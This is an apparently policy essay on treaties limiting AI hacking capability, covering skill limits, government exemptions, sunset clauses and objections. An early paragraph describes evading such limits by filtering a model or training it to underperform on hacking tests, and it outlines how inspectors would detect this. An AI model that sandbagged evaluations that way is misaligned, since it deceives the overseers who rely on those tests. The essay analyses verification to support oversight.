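But nobody can run the test before the model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they use computing thresholds because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A skill limit therefore works best as a condition of release. This matters most for models with public weights, because a developer cannot undo publication. A skill limit also comes too late for models that are already public. Nobody can recall every copy of those models, whereas the naval powers could scrap their ships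 under the 1922 treaty.

The easiest way to evade an agreement is to hide a model's hacking skill, by adding filters or training the model to do badly on tests. Inspectors could turn off the filters and fine-tune the model on a few hundred hacking contest sessions to see whether the skill returns. They should do this for any model with public weights, even if they don't suspect evasion, because its users can make the same changes.

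A legal limit also needs a more stable measure than hacking tests have provided so far. Under a CyberGym limit of 70%, Anthropic's revision of its score for Opus 4.6 from 67% to 74% would have made the model illegal even though the model hadn't changed. Defenders need models that find flaws, so it would make more sense to limit a model's ability to build complete exploits against well-protected software. But if exploit building improves along with programming, a strict limit would eventually block the best coding models. No government is likely to accept that, so the limit would have to be high.

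### The exemption for governments

States would want any of these rules to exempt their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Pall Mall code already accepts government use of hacking tools. The far stricter draft by Scher and colleagues allows lighter checks at sensitive government sites, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. They admit that the agreement might suffer if members thought this was unfair.

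An exemption would make agreement easier, because no government would have to give up a weapon or let a rival inspect its agencies. But the United States and China would go on training hacking models for their own use, so the agreement could no longer reduce the danger they pose to each other. It could only slow the spread of hacking skill to criminals and to states without large cyber agencies. Those states might well object, as many non-nuclear states object to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five powers keep their nuclear weapons.

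Exempt material can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used one of these tools, the EternalBlue exploit, in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations. A collection of military hacking environments, or a model trained in them, would be at least as useful to a thief as those tools.

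Contractors are a more routine problem. An AI company could train a model for an intelligence agency under the exemption and then use the same environments, or sessions recorded from that model, to improve its commercial products. A treaty would need to forbid this transfer explicitly, but inspectors could check compliance only on the commercial side because they would have no access to the agency's work.

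### How the limits would end

Finke compares several ways to end an agreement that limits AI training. He thinks a good condition for relaxing the limits should track the real risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough control over their own affairs and have worked in earlier treaties. The treaties he surveyed rely mostly on time limits and rights to withdraw, and none specifies a goal that would end the whole agreement once members reached it.

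He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. With four months' notice, a state could withdraw because of extraordinary events. Four months is about the shortest time in which a leading AI data centre has been built.

That reasoning does not apply to hacking material. A state that leaves the agreement needs no new data centre and could start training the same day. Finke also warns that developers could use the time before a fixed expiry date to prepare. They could collect thousands of hacking environments, claim that these were for safety tests, and train on them all as soon as the limit ended.

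Five years also looks too long for a limit whose benefit is so uncertain. Opus 5 took about three and a half months to pass Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A two-year limit that lapses unless a controlled experiment supports it might be better. Members would fund the experiment, which has not yet been done and would compare two models that are identical except that only one was trained on hacking material. If the model trained without it did nearly as well, the limit would end. Both governments could observe the experiment, though they might still disagree about whether the result applied to much larger models.

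Counting attacks would be a poor substitute because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep an agreement in force could cause incidents on purpose.

He suggests that limits on dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, might need no such condition, because they address the risk directly. He also says that nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that a cheat could not exploit. Members would also have to keep revising any limit on hacking skill, because the danger of a given skill changes as defenders repair their software. For example, a model that can exploit flaws in version 147 of Firefox poses little threat through them once everyone has updated.

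### Arguments for and against

Supporters of a limit can argue that even a short delay is worthwhile if developers only have to drop their cybersecurity tasks. Organisations in Cyentia's data took about a month to fix half of their vulnerable systems, which is shorter than a three-month delay. But defenders can only patch flaws that somebody has found. If every developer left out hacking practice, there might be no model like Mythos Preview to lend to defenders, and the limit would delay defence as well as attack. A restricted release gives defenders a head start, which a uniform limit on training does not.

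Arms-control sceptics would reply that the agreement would bind only those who intended to keep it, because a few people with eight chips could break it in an afternoon and each government would assume that the other was doing so. They are right about small training runs. Their argument is weaker against rules for large companies, which have many employees and a reputation to protect. It also depends on how much hacking practice improves a model, which is uncertain. The sceptics' case is much stronger if practice helps a great deal, because cheats would then gain a large advantage. If it helps little, the agreement would be easier to keep but would also achieve less.

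Security researchers have good reason to worry about new rules, since the Wassenaar controls discouraged some legitimate work that they did not cover. Researchers can fairly expect lawyers at universities and small firms to read any new rule as broadly as possible. This is a decisive objection to a publication ban, but a weaker one to a reward limit for large training runs, which would leave Ana's writeup legal and affect only a few companies. The limit would still hurt researchers who build automatic repair tools if the drafters failed to separate bug tests from exploits, so those researchers ought to help write that definition.

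Developers of open models would say that limits on training hurt them most. OpenAI and Anthropic can give a model strong hacking skill and then control who uses it, whereas a developer that publishes weights would have to leave the skill out for everybody. That would leave the best defensive tools with a few companies, mostly American, and out of reach of hospitals or small governments that need to run a model on their own machines. Leaving the skill out might also achieve nothing, because anyone can fine-tune it back in.

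The first complaint is a reason to apply a reward limit to closed models as well. But open and closed models are also treated differently because their risks differ. A company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but cannot withdraw published weights. Researchers can test the complaint about fine-tuning on the models whose hacking skill Tencent and Moonshot AI say they reduced. If outsiders can restore that skill in a few hours, the open developers are right that limiting their training is nearly pointless. If restoring it takes months of practice in expensive environments, leaving it out of a published model would protect people for at least that long.
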